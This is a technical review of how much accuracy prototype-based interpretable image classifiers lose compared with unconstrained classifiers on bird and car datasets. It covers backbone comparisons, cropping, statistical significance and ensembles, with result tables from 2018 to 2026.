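# The accuracy gap between prototype networks and unconstrained image classifiers

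## What is compared and how the gap is measured

A prototype network is an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned examples called prototypes. Each prototype is a vector of numbers that people usually view as a patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular sparrow. The class scores depend only on the similarities, so the comparisons can explain a decision by showing which patches resemble each other and how much each resemblance contributed. An ordinary, unconstrained classifier can use the same visual information in whatever way lowers its training error, but it does not provide such an explanation.

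Researchers disagree about how much the prototype constraint reduces accuracy, and even whether it does. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the first part-prototype network, and reported a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points on photographs of birds. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on such models and still listed uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people tend to prefer black boxes. Yet *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reported a prototype network that beat its unconstrained counterpart on all five of the paper's main datasets. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups make different comparisons.

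### Two heads on one backbone

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, a large pretrained network, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and the head turns that grid into one raw score, or logit, per class. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) writes the classifier as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ is the backbone and h the head. To measure how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes, one keeps φ and swaps h. But training often changes the backbone along with the head, so "the same backbone" usually means the same architecture and starting weights.

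In ProtoPNet's bird experiments an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7, which makes 49 vectors. Each belongs to a square of about 32 pixels a side, although it also carries information from the surroundings. An ordinary head averages the 49 vectors into a single vector z̄ and applies a linear layer:

logit of class c = w_c · z̄ + b_c

Both steps are linear, so the result is the same as scoring every patch separately and averaging the scores. The weights w_c can point in any direction that improves classification, and they don't have to correspond to a picture a person could look at.

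ProtoPNet's head works differently. Chen and colleagues first add two small convolutional layers, which recompute each of the 49 vectors and set its length to 128, 256 or 512 numbers. They give every class ten prototypes of that same length, which makes 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. The network then measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and each patch, and converts it into a similarity:

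similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. A distant patch scores close to zero, and the score rises steeply as the distance shrinks, from about 0.7 at d² = 1 to 2.4 at d² = 0.1 and 4.6 at d² = 0.01. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

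Max pooling comes next. For each prototype the network keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and drops the other 48. The last layer multiplies the surviving 2,000 numbers by weights and adds them up, with no constant term:

logit of class c = Σ_j w_cj · s_j

where s_j is the best similarity found for prototype j. Chen and colleagues start the weight at 1 where the prototype belongs to class c and at −0.5 where it belongs to another class. Elhadri and colleagues describe these final weights as constrained to be positive, but the original design has no such rule.

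Training runs in three stages, which researchers can repeat in a cycle:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed. The loss adds two terms to the usual classification error. A cluster term rewards each training image for having at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class, and a separation term rewards it for keeping its patches away from the prototypes of other classes.
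2. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. Only after this step is a prototype literally part of a photograph.
3. The last layer alone trains again, with a penalty that pushes the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes towards zero. The purpose is to discourage reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

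Projection moves the prototypes after training has set them, and max pooling discards most of the grid, so both are plausible causes of a drop in accuracy.

Later prototype networks are built differently. OPAL's prototypes are fixed, mutually perpendicular axes, five per class, and the backbone learns to align its features with them in a single stage, without projection. ProtoQuant leaves the backbone unchanged and learns a set of prototypes shared by all classes. The term "prototype network" therefore covers designs whose constraints differ considerably in strictness, so a small accuracy gap for one design is weak evidence of a small gap for another.

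### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from fine-grained datasets, whose classes are all varieties of one kind of thing. The standard one is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered the pictures from Flickr and warned in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even for expert bird watchers. Their baseline correctly identified 10.3% of the birds. The official split has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, or about 30 of each per species.

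Stanford Cars (Cars) has 16,185 images of 196 car models, according to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), and 8,041 of the images form the test set. Some studies add Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and Oxford Flowers (102 categories). ImageNet-1K (ImageNet) differs from these datasets in covering 1,000 everyday categories, with about 1.28 million training images. Researchers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images.

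ImageNet also matters for the bird results, because most backbones are pretrained on it. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that the two datasets overlap, so a pretrained network may already have been trained on some of the test images. Two networks that start from the same weights share that advantage, but networks with different pretraining may not.

Studies also differ, less visibly, in whether they crop the images. Every CUB image comes with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn by hand around the bird. Some researchers crop each image to this box before training and testing, and others use the full photograph. Cropping makes the task easier because the model doesn't have to find the bird. Chen and colleagues list results for several older models under both conditions. B-CNN scored 85.1% on cropped images and 84.1% on full ones, while CAM, a simpler method, fell from 70.5% to 63.0%. ProtoPNet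 was 4 to 6 points lower on full images, depending on the backbone.

Papers on prototype networks commonly crop the images in CUB. Carretero and colleagues crop CUB and Dogs but not Cars. Chen and colleagues trained their ordinary baselines on the same crops as ProtoPNet, which keeps that comparison fair. Comparing a prototype network's accuracy on cropped images with an unconstrained classifier's accuracy on full images understates the gap.

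### Two gaps

The same-backbone gap is the accuracy of the prototype network minus that of an unconstrained classifier with the same backbone, data and training effort. The gap to the best models is calculated the same way, but against the best unconstrained classifier known on the dataset, whatever its size or pretraining. Both gaps are negative when the prototype network is less accurate.

OPAL shows how far apart the two can lie. On CUB it scored 85.6%, and an ordinary classifier with the same backbone, a fairly small one called ConvNeXt-Tiny, scored 84.2%. The same-backbone gap is +1.4 points. For the best models, take the 93.1% that Chou, Kao and Lin (2023), in *Fine-grained Visual Classification with High-temperature Refinement and Background Suppression*, reached with a network called HERBS. Two strong unconstrained models of 2025 both stopped at 92.7%: one from Zhang, Li and colleagues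 (2025), in *H3Former*, the other from *Beyond Frequency* (2025). Against HERBS, OPAL is 7.5 points behind. A little arithmetic shows where the deficit comes from:

gap to the best models = same-backbone gap + (baseline − best model)

−7.5 = 1.4 + (84.2 − 93.1)

The bracket compares two ordinary classifiers, neither of which is a prototype network. One uses a small backbone and 224-pixel images, and the other uses a much larger backbone, Swin-Large, and 384-pixel images. Chou and colleagues got 92.0% from Swin-Large before adding their modules, so 7.8 of the 8.9 points in the bracket came before those modules. They also used full photographs, while Carretero and colleagues used crops. If both had used the same kind of image, OPAL would probably trail by more.

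The pattern is milder on Cars. OPAL scored 90.3%, which is 2.5 points above its baseline's 87.8% and 4.5 points below the 94.8% that *Beyond Frequency* reports for an unconstrained model.

Someone choosing a classifier for actual use will care about the gap to the best models, since they don't have to use ConvNeXt-Tiny. The same-backbone gap is the right measure of how much accuracy the constraint loses, but it is reliable only if the baseline is. Janusz and colleagues report 88.4% on CUB for an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny under a different training recipe. Against that figure, OPAL's lead of 1.4 points would become a deficit of 2.8.

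### How large a gap has to be

A test set is a sample. Another 5,794 photographs of the same 200 species would give a slightly different accuracy, and the standard error describes the typical size of that wobble. For a model with true accuracy p on n test images it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For an accuracy of 85% on CUB, this gives a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 5,794) = 0.0047, or 0.47 percentage points. If the errors of the two accuracies being compared are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.47² + 0.47²) = 0.66 points. By convention, chance is considered an unlikely explanation for a difference only if it exceeds about two standard errors.

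| Dataset | Test images | Assumed accuracy | Standard error of one model | Standard error of a difference | Smallest clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 5,794 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| Cars | 8,041 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

*The last three columns are in percentage points.*

A gap of half a point on CUB is therefore best treated as a tie, while a gap of three points is real, whatever its cause. OPAL's lead of 1.4 points on CUB is only just large enough to count as real. On ImageNet it scored 76.1% against 76.7% for its baseline. That loss of 0.6 points is also a little over two standard errors, so it is about as well supported as the larger gain on CUB. The top two scores on CUB, 93.1% and 92.7%, differ by less than one standard error, so the top models are effectively tied.

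Assuming independence overstates the uncertainty in the gap, because both networks classify the same photographs and tend to get the same ones wrong. *Elusive Images* (2024) gives the example of a Pomarine Jaeger in CUB that every leading model it examined misclassifies. Such an image lowers both accuracies equally and doesn't change the difference between them. A paired test accounts for this overlap. McNemar's, the best known, ignores the images that both models get right or both get wrong, and tests whether one model is right on more of the remaining images than chance would explain.

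A paired test can be much more precise. If two models were each 85% accurate and made independent errors, exactly one of them would be correct on about 1,480 of CUB's test images. If that number were only 580, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would fall from 0.66 to about 0.42 percentage points, making a gap of 0.8 points easier to distinguish from chance. However, a paired test requires both models' answers for each image, which a table of accuracies does not include.

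Accuracy also varies from one training run to the next, because training involves random choices such as the order of the images. Chen and colleagues trained each bird network three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points. Carretero and colleagues, also with three runs, report 0.2 for OPAL on CUB and 0.1 for its baseline. All three runs are tested on the same 5,794 photographs, so the ± 0.2 in "85.6 ± 0.2" reflects variation between training runs and excludes the sampling error of the test set, which is more than twice as large.

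Repeated runs by one team also don't show whether other teams would get the same results. A blog post from a lab at George Washington University (2024) lists reruns of four published CUB models. Three came within 0.1 points of the original figures, including HERBS at 93.01%. The fourth, IELT, reached 91.27%, about half a point below the published 91.8%. *Elusive Images* reports that the improvements claimed for new methods often amount to tenths of a percent, so this shortfall is larger than many of them.

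## Single prototype networks on birds and cars, 2018 to 2026

The first results for prototype networks were mixed. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six backbones from the VGG (2014), ResNet (2015) and DenseNet (2016) families of convolutional networks. (The number in a backbone's name is its layer count.) They started every network from ImageNet weights and trained it on cropped CUB images. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the same images with each backbone.

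ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary classifier on the two VGG backbones, with 76.1% against 74.6% on VGG-16 and 78.0% against 75.1% on VGG-19. It was less accurate on the four newer backbones, with 79.2% against 82.3% on ResNet-34, 78.0% against 81.5% on ResNet-152, 80.2% against 80.5% on DenseNet-121 and 80.1% against 82.2% on DenseNet-161.

The same-backbone gap runs from +2.9 to −3.5 points and averages −0.8. At accuracies near 80%, two standard errors of a difference on CUB are about 1.5 points. By that measure, DenseNet-121 is a tie, VGG-16 is borderline and the other four gaps are statistically significant. The VGG networks are also the weakest of the six as ordinary classifiers, so ProtoPNet's lead on them is of limited use. If the backbone can be chosen freely, the best ProtoPNet reaches 80.2% and the best ordinary classifier 82.3%, a gap of −2.1 points.

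### ProtoPNet on full photographs and on cars

Results on cropped images understate the accuracy loss. Chen and colleagues also trained three ProtoPNets on full CUB photographs. These networks scored 72.7% (VGG-19), 74.4% (DenseNet-121) and 75.7% (DenseNet-161), but the paper gave no ordinary classifiers with the same backbones for comparison. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) retrained ProtoPNet on full images and lists an ordinary baseline for each backbone. Its retrained networks come within 0.4 percentage points of all three original figures, so the retraining looks faithful.

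On every one of the six backbones, ProtoPNet compares less well with its baseline on full images than on crops:

- VGG-16 goes from a lead of 1.5 points to a deficit of 0.6.
- VGG-19 keeps a lead, but it shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.3.
- ResNet-34 goes from −3.1 to −3.6, and ResNet-152 from −3.5 to −4.9.
- DenseNet-121 goes from −0.3 to −4.2, and DenseNet-161 from −2.1 to −4.6.

The average gap is −2.8 points on full images and −0.8 on cropped images. The often-quoted maximum loss of 3.5 points therefore holds only for images cropped to a manually drawn box around the bird. The gap may be larger on full images partly because they contain more background that can produce an accidental match under max pooling.

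The gap to the best models was much larger. On full photographs, Chen and colleagues list 84.1% for B-CNN, 85.3% for RA-CNN and 86.5% for MA-CNN. The last two find informative regions of the image before classifying it, and RA-CNN uses a separate network to select the next region to examine. None of the three has to score a class by similarity to prototypes. The best single ProtoPNet was 10.8 points behind MA-CNN.

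Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy on Cars was within 3 points of its baselines. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) lists ProtoPNet's accuracy with ResNet-34 as 86.1%. The strongest unconstrained models that Chen and colleagues cite had reached 91.3% to 92.8%, so a single ProtoPNet was up to 6.7 points behind. Combining several ProtoPNets made the gap much smaller but required several times as many prototypes.

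### Fewer prototypes

Two successors to ProtoPNet were designed to give shorter explanations. Many of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes show nearly the same thing. For example, two species of sparrow may each have their own prototype for an eye.

*ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges similar prototypes, so that several classes share them. It counts two prototypes as similar if they respond in nearly the same way to all the patches in the training set, even when their vectors are far apart. It retrains the last layer after each round of merging.

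On cropped CUB images with ImageNet backbones, Rymarczyk and colleagues' ProtoPShare scored 74.7% on ResNet-34 with 400 prototypes, 73.6% on ResNet-152 with 1,000, 74.7% on DenseNet-121 with 1,000 and 76.5% on DenseNet-161 with 600. They did not report results for an ordinary classifier. ProtoPShare scored 3.6 to 5.5 points lower than the ProtoPNets of Chen and colleagues, which used the same backbones and crops, and 5.7 to 7.9 points lower than Chen and colleagues' ordinary classifiers.

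Merging prototypes still worked better than training with fewer from the outset. When Rymarczyk and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with only the reduced number of prototypes, it scored 72.6% on ResNet-34 and only 46.2% on DenseNet-121.

ProtoTree, by Nauta and colleagues, arranges the prototypes in a binary decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype. The network finds the image patch nearest to it, at distance d, and sends the image right with probability e^(−d) and left with probability 1 − e^(−d). Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities, and the prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. After pruning, the CUB tree has about 200 prototypes, and the most probable path has about eight decisions.

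ProtoTree scored 82.2% on CUB and 86.6% on Cars, averaged over five runs. Nauta and colleagues compare these figures with 79.2% and 86.1% for ProtoPNet and conclude that their tree is more accurate, but the CUB comparison is unequal. ProtoPNet's 79.2% comes from a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, while ProtoTree uses the larger ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The images also differ. Nauta and colleagues trained on full photographs and on crops made with the bounding boxes, then tested on full photographs.

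A fairer comparison is with the ProtoPNet that *Deformable ProtoPNet* retrained using a ResNet-50 also pretrained on iNaturalist, which scored 81.1% on full images. Against this model, ProtoTree's lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.1, less than two standard errors. Its 0.5-point lead on Cars is also too small to be meaningful. ProtoTree therefore probably matched ProtoPNet's accuracy with a tenth of the prototypes.

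Nauta and colleagues did not train an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison, so they did not measure ProtoTree's accuracy gap on the same backbone. The best of the unconstrained models they list with the same image size, 224 by 224 pixels, reached 87.5% on CUB and 93.8% on Cars, which was 5.3 and 7.2 points above ProtoTree. Unconstrained models using larger images had already reached 90.4% on CUB.

### Better use of the same backbones

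Three models from 2021 aimed more directly at accuracy.

TesNet trains the prototypes of each class to be orthogonal, so that each one captures something different. Its single-network scores appear in Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*. On CUB, they are 82.7% with ResNet-34, 82.8% with ResNet-152, 84.8% with DenseNet-121 and 84.6% with DenseNet-161. These are 0.4 to 4.3 points higher than the scores of the ordinary classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained with the same backbones. On Cars, TesNet reached 92.6% with ResNet-34, 6.5 points higher than ProtoPNet.

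Different teams trained TesNet and the 2018 baselines, so TesNet's higher accuracy may be due to better training. The figures suggest that orthogonal prototypes can match the accuracy of an ordinary head, but they don't show that orthogonal prototypes can exceed it.

*Deformable ProtoPNet* includes its own baselines. Each of its prototypes is a 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 grid of small pieces, and each piece can shift position to follow the bird's pose. Similarity depends only on the angle between vectors and no longer on their length. The training loss also changes, to force the classes apart by a margin.

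With 2-by-2 prototypes on full CUB images, the model scored higher than its baseline on all seven backbones tested. The size of the lead varies a great deal:

- On VGG-16 and VGG-19 it is 4.8 and 4.7 points.
- On ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 it is 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 points. Each of these is smaller than two standard errors.
- On ResNet-50 it is 7.7 points, with 86.4% against 78.7%.

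Later papers tend to quote the ResNet-50 result, but it is the least reliable measure of the gap. ResNet-50 was the only backbone with iNaturalist weights, and its baseline may not have used them. The baseline's 78.7% falls between the 76.0% of ResNet-34 and the 79.2% of ResNet-152, both pretrained on ImageNet.

On the four backbones where Deformable ProtoPNet had a small lead over the ordinary classifier, the retrained ProtoPNet was 3.6 to 4.9 points behind that classifier. All three models used the same backbone, pretraining and images in each comparison, so this is the best evidence from the period that a better prototype head can close the same-backbone gap. The result does depend on the settings, since with 3-by-3 prototypes Deformable ProtoPNet was 0.3 to 1.8 points behind the ordinary classifier on ResNet-152 and the two DenseNets. The movable pieces also contributed little. Fixing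 the 2-by-2 prototypes in place changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

The third model is ProtoPool, from the same group as ProtoPShare. It gives each class ten slots, and training assigns each slot a prototype from a shared pool, so no merging step is needed. It also scores images differently, subtracting a prototype's average similarity over all patches from its highest similarity to any one patch. This gives a prototype that weakly resembles the whole image a lower score than one that strongly resembles a single spot.

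ProtoPool needs only 202 prototypes for CUB. On cropped images with ImageNet backbones, it scored 80.3% with ResNet-34, 81.5% with ResNet-152, 73.6% with DenseNet-121 and 80.3% with DenseNet-161. With ResNet-50 and iNaturalist weights, it scored 85.5%. On Cars, it scored 89.3% with ResNet-34 and 88.9% with ResNet-50.

Rymarczyk and colleagues compare ProtoPool only with other prototype networks. Compared with Chen and colleagues' ordinary classifiers, ProtoPool ties on ResNet-152 and trails by about 2 points on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-161, and by 6.9 points on DenseNet-121. The 6.9-point gap is odd because the same design did well on the other backbones, and it shows that a result from a single backbone can be misleading.

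Progress in these years is easier to judge with the backbone held fixed. On cropped birds, with a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoPNet reaches 79.2%, ProtoPShare 74.7%, TesNet 82.7% and ProtoPool 80.3%, so the best successor gained 3.5 points. Headline scores rose about twice as much, to 86.4%, and much of the extra gain came from switching to a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. On Cars, where iNaturalist pretraining has no obvious benefit, the ResNet-34 scores are 86.1% for ProtoPNet, 86.4% for ProtoPShare, 92.6% for TesNet and 89.3% for ProtoPool.

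### Newer backbones

From 2022 onwards, researchers moved prototype networks to more modern backbones, including ConvNeXt-Tiny and DeiT-Small. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network with an updated design. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and passes information between every pair of patches.

Janusz and colleagues list results for three such models next to ordinary classifiers with the same backbones:

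- PIP-Net, from 2023, adds a round of training without labels, meant to make its prototypes agree better with what people see as similar. It doesn't tie its prototypes to actual training patches. With ConvNeXt-Tiny it scored 84.3% on CUB and 88.2% on Cars, while the ordinary classifier scored 88.4% and 92.4%. With ResNet-50 it scored 82.0% and 86.5%, against 84.5% and 89.0%.
- ProtoPFormer, from 2022, adapts prototypes to vision transformers. With DeiT-Small it scored 84.9% on CUB and 90.1% on Cars, against 86.9% and 89.9% for the ordinary classifier.
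- ProtoViT, from 2024, is also built for transformers. It scored 85.4% and 91.8% with DeiT-Small.

PIP-Net trails the ordinary classifier by about 4 points on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 2.5 on ResNet-50, with nearly the same gaps on birds and cars. The two transformer models, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT, trail by 1.5 to 2 points on birds, but on cars ProtoPFormer ties and ProtoViT leads by 1.9. These gaps are approximate because Janusz and colleagues trained the ordinary classifiers with their own recipe, while the three prototype networks were trained with other recipes.

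ProtoQuant, which Janusz and colleagues published in February 2026, allows a much closer comparison because its frozen backbone gives the prototype head and the ordinary head identical features. They keep the ordinary head for checking their prototypes, and it can already tell CUB's species apart. The backbone was evidently trained on birds as part of an ordinary classifier before they froze it.

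On CUB, ProtoQuant scored 82.5% against 84.5% with ResNet-50, 87.6% against 88.4% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, and 86.9% against 86.9% with DeiT-Small. On Cars, with the backbones in the same order, it scored 88.2% against 89.0%, 92.6% against 92.4%, and 91.0% against 89.9%. The average gap is −0.9 points on CUB and +0.2 on Cars. Only the 2.0-point loss on CUB with ResNet-50 and the 1.1-point gain on Cars with DeiT-Small exceed two standard errors.

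Janusz and colleagues select the training checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and then report that accuracy, which probably raises the scores slightly. This would affect the gap only if they chose the baseline checkpoints differently. The explanations are also a concern, because the CUB scores come from models in which each class can use a shared set of thousands of prototypes. With a limit of ten per class, as in ProtoPNet, accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny drops to 86.1% even after further training.

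OPAL has the more favorable gap on CUB with the same ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, but its accuracy there is 2.0 points lower than ProtoQuant's.

The table lists representative results for single networks. The images column refers to CUB, and the last column gives the ordinary classifier's result from the same paper, where there is one.

| Model | Backbone | CUB images | Pretraining | CUB | Cars | Ordinary classifier (CUB / Cars) |
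|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2018) | VGG-19 | cropped | ImageNet | 78.0 | – | 75.1 / – |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | cropped | ImageNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 82.3 / – |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | cropped | ImageNet | 80.1 | – | 82.2 / – |
| ProtoPNet, retrained (2021) | DenseNet-161 | full | ImageNet | 75.4 | – | 80.0 / – |
| ProtoPNet, retrained (2021) | ResNet-50 | full | iNaturalist | 81.1 | – | 78.7 (weights unclear) / – |
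| ProtoPShare (2020) | ResNet-34 | cropped | ImageNet | 74.7 | 86.4 | none |
| ProtoTree (2020) | ResNet-50 | full and cropped in training, full in testing | iNaturalist for CUB, ImageNet for Cars | 82.2 | 86.6 | none |
| TesNet (2021) | ResNet-34 | cropped | ImageNet | 82.7 | 92.6 | – |
| TesNet | DenseNet-121 | cropped | ImageNet | 84.8 | 92.0 | – |
| Deformable ProtoPNet (2021) | DenseNet-161 | full | ImageNet | 81.2 | – | 80.0 / – |
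| Deformable ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | full | iNaturalist | 86.4 | – | 78.7 (weights unclear) / – |
| ProtoPool (2021) | ResNet-34 | cropped | ImageNet | 80.3 | 89.3 | none |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | cropped | iNaturalist for CUB, ImageNet for Cars | 85.5 | 88.9 | none |
| ProtoPFormer (2022) | DeiT-Small | not stated | not stated | 84.9 | 90.1 | – |
| PIP-Net (2023) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | not stated | not stated | 84.3 | 88.2 | – |
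| ProtoViT (2024) | DeiT-Small | not stated | not stated | 85.4 | 91.8 | – |
| ProtoQuant (2026) | ResNet-50 | not stated | ImageNet | 82.5 | 88.2 | 84.5 / 89.0 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | not stated | ImageNet | 87.6 | 92.6 | 88.4 / 92.4 |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | not stated | ImageNet | 86.9 | 91.0 | 86.9 / 89.9 |

*Accuracies in percent. The figures for TesNet, and the Cars figure for ProtoPShare, come from Rymarczyk and colleagues; those for ProtoPFormer, PIP-Net and ProtoViT come from Janusz and colleagues. "Not stated" refers to the source of the figure. A dash means that the source gives no such figure.*

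### The gap to the best models today

The best unconstrained results found are still 93.1% on CUB, from HERBS, and 94.8% on Cars, from *Beyond Frequency*. Results on these datasets are scattered over many papers, so higher scores may well exist, especially on Cars, and would widen the gaps below.

The highest CUB score in the table is ProtoQuant's 87.6% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, 5.5 points below HERBS. On Cars, ProtoQuant and TesNet share the highest score, 92.6%, which is 2.2 points below the unconstrained score. InfoDisent, a 2024 prototype network that Janusz and colleagues list at 92.9% with ResNet-50, would narrow the Cars gap to 1.9 points. These figures exclude prototype networks built on foundation models such as DINOv2, which are pretrained on a different scale.

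Splitting ProtoQuant's deficit into its two parts, as for OPAL earlier, shows that the prototypes account for little of it:

CUB: −5.5 = −0.8 + (88.4 − 93.1)

Cars: −2.2 = +0.2 + (92.4 − 94.8)

On birds, 4.7 of the 5.5 points separate one ordinary classifier from another. On cars, the whole deficit lies between the ordinary classifiers.

The same sum for 2018 gives a rough idea of what has changed. The best single ProtoPNet on full photographs scored 75.7%, an ordinary DenseNet-161 scored 80.0% in the later retraining, and MA-CNN scored 86.5%:

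CUB in 2018: −10.8 = −4.3 + (80.0 − 86.5)

The gap to the best models on CUB has therefore roughly halved, from 10.8 points to 5.5. About 3.5 points of the drop come from the smaller same-backbone gap, and the other 1.8 come from a smaller gap between ordinary backbones of modest size and the best models. This split is approximate because different teams trained the baselines and because Janusz and colleagues don't say whether they cropped the photographs to the birds. If they did, the current gap on full photographs would be larger than 5.5 points.

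The pattern was different for cars. A single ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 was 6.7 points behind the best model of its time, but in 2021 TesNet reached 92.6%, within 1.2 points of the 93.8% that Nauta and colleagues had listed for unconstrained models a year earlier. Five years later, ProtoQuant only matched TesNet's score, with a newer backbone, while the unconstrained figure had risen by a point.

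## Ensembles as the route to parity

Early claims that prototype networks are as accurate as unconstrained classifiers rest mostly on ensembles, which add or average the outputs of several separately trained networks. On cropped CUB images, the best single ProtoPNet scored 80.2%, while an ensemble of three ProtoPNets scored 84.8%. Chen and colleagues described the ensemble's accuracy as on par with some of the best deep models trained on cropped images.

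### Adding logits

Each network classifies the image on its own. The ensemble then adds up the logits class by class and predicts the class with the highest total:

combined logit of class c = Σ_m (logit of class c in network m)

Adding the networks' logits needs no further training. It gives the same prediction as averaging them, because dividing the totals by the number of networks doesn't change which class comes first.

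Suppose a photograph shows a clay-colored sparrow and three networks have to tell it from a Brewer's sparrow. The logits below are invented.

| Network | Clay-colored sparrow | Brewer's sparrow | Margin for the right species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.0 | 11.0 | +3.0 |
| B | 12.5 | 13.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 15.0 | 12.5 | +2.5 |
| Sum | 41.5 | 37.0 | +4.5 |

Network B alone would get the bird wrong, but A and C outweigh it. Adding logits can overrule a majority. If C had also preferred the Brewer's sparrow by 1.0, the sum would still favor the right species by 1.0, because A's margin is larger than the other two combined. But if all three networks make the same mistake, perhaps because a twig hides the bird's crown, the ensemble makes it too.

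A simple model shows how much depends on this overlap. Treat each network's margin as an average value plus a random error, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two networks. Adding M networks makes the average margin larger relative to its random error by a factor of

√( M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) )

For three networks, the factor is 1.73 if the errors are independent, 1.22 if their correlation ρ is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical. If the errors are normally distributed and each network chooses correctly between two species 80% of the time, the ensemble is right about 93% of the time in the first case, 85% in the second and 80% in the third. At ρ = 0.5, going from three networks to five raises accuracy by only about one percentage point.

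Real networks share many of their errors. In *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary fine-grained classifiers by ten methods, with five copies of each that differed only in the randomness of training. On CUB, all five copies of a method were right on at least 73% of the test images, and all five were wrong on 6% to 9%. When they instead took one network from each of five different methods, all five were wrong on fewer images. Their ensembles were right on most of the images that at least three of the five networks classified correctly, and on almost none of those that only one did.

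### The reported results

ProtoPNet's successors used ensembles too. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced TesNet, reports an ensemble of three networks. Nauta and colleagues combined three and five ProtoTrees, and Rymarczyk and colleagues did the same with ProtoPool. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, a different group) reports ensembles of three and five ST-ProtoPNets. It also lists a five-network ensemble of Deformable ProtoPNet.

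| Model | Test set | Single networks | Three networks | Five networks | Prototypes in the largest ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CUB, cropped | 78.0, 79.2, 80.2 | 84.8 | – | 6,000 |
| ProtoPNet | CUB, full | 72.7, 74.4, 75.7 | 80.8 | – | 6,000 |
| ProtoPNet | Cars | 89.4, 88.8, 87.7 (retrained) | 91.4 | – | 5,880 |
| ProtoTree | CUB, full | 82.2 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 1,008 |
| ProtoTree | Cars | 86.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 977 |
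| TesNet | CUB, cropped | 81.4, 82.8, 84.8 | 86.2 | – | 6,000 |
| TesNet | CUB, full | 77.5, 80.2, 79.6 | 83.5 | – | 6,000 |
| TesNet | Cars, full | 89.5, 90.0, 89.8 | 93.1 | – | 5,880 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | CUB, full | 86.4 (best) | – | 87.8 | – |
| ProtoPool | CUB, cropped | 85.5 (best) | 87.5 | 87.6 | 1,010 |
| ProtoPool | Cars | 89.3, 88.9 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 975 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | CUB, cropped | 86.1 (best) | 87.9 | 88.1 | 10,000 |
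| ST-ProtoPNet | CUB, full | 88.0 (best) | 88.2 | 88.4 | 40,000 |

*Accuracies in percent. For ProtoPNet and TesNet, the single scores belong to the backbones in the ensemble. The single ProtoPNets on Cars come from the TesNet paper's retraining on cropped images. For ProtoTree, the single score is an average over five runs. Prototype counts for TesNet and ST-ProtoPNet follow from the number per class and assume that ensemble members are the same size as the single networks.*

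The gains are largest for the oldest and weakest models. An ensemble of three ProtoPNets scores 5.7 points above its members' average on cropped CUB images and 6.5 points above it on full ones. TesNet gains 3.2 and 4.4 points respectively. ProtoPool's five-network ensemble is only 2.1 points better than its best single network on CUB. ST-ProtoPNet gains 2.0 points on cropped images and 0.4 on full ones. On full images, its ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist, already scores 88.0%, while no other backbone exceeds 82.7%. The fourth and fifth networks add at most 0.6 points on CUB in any of these models.

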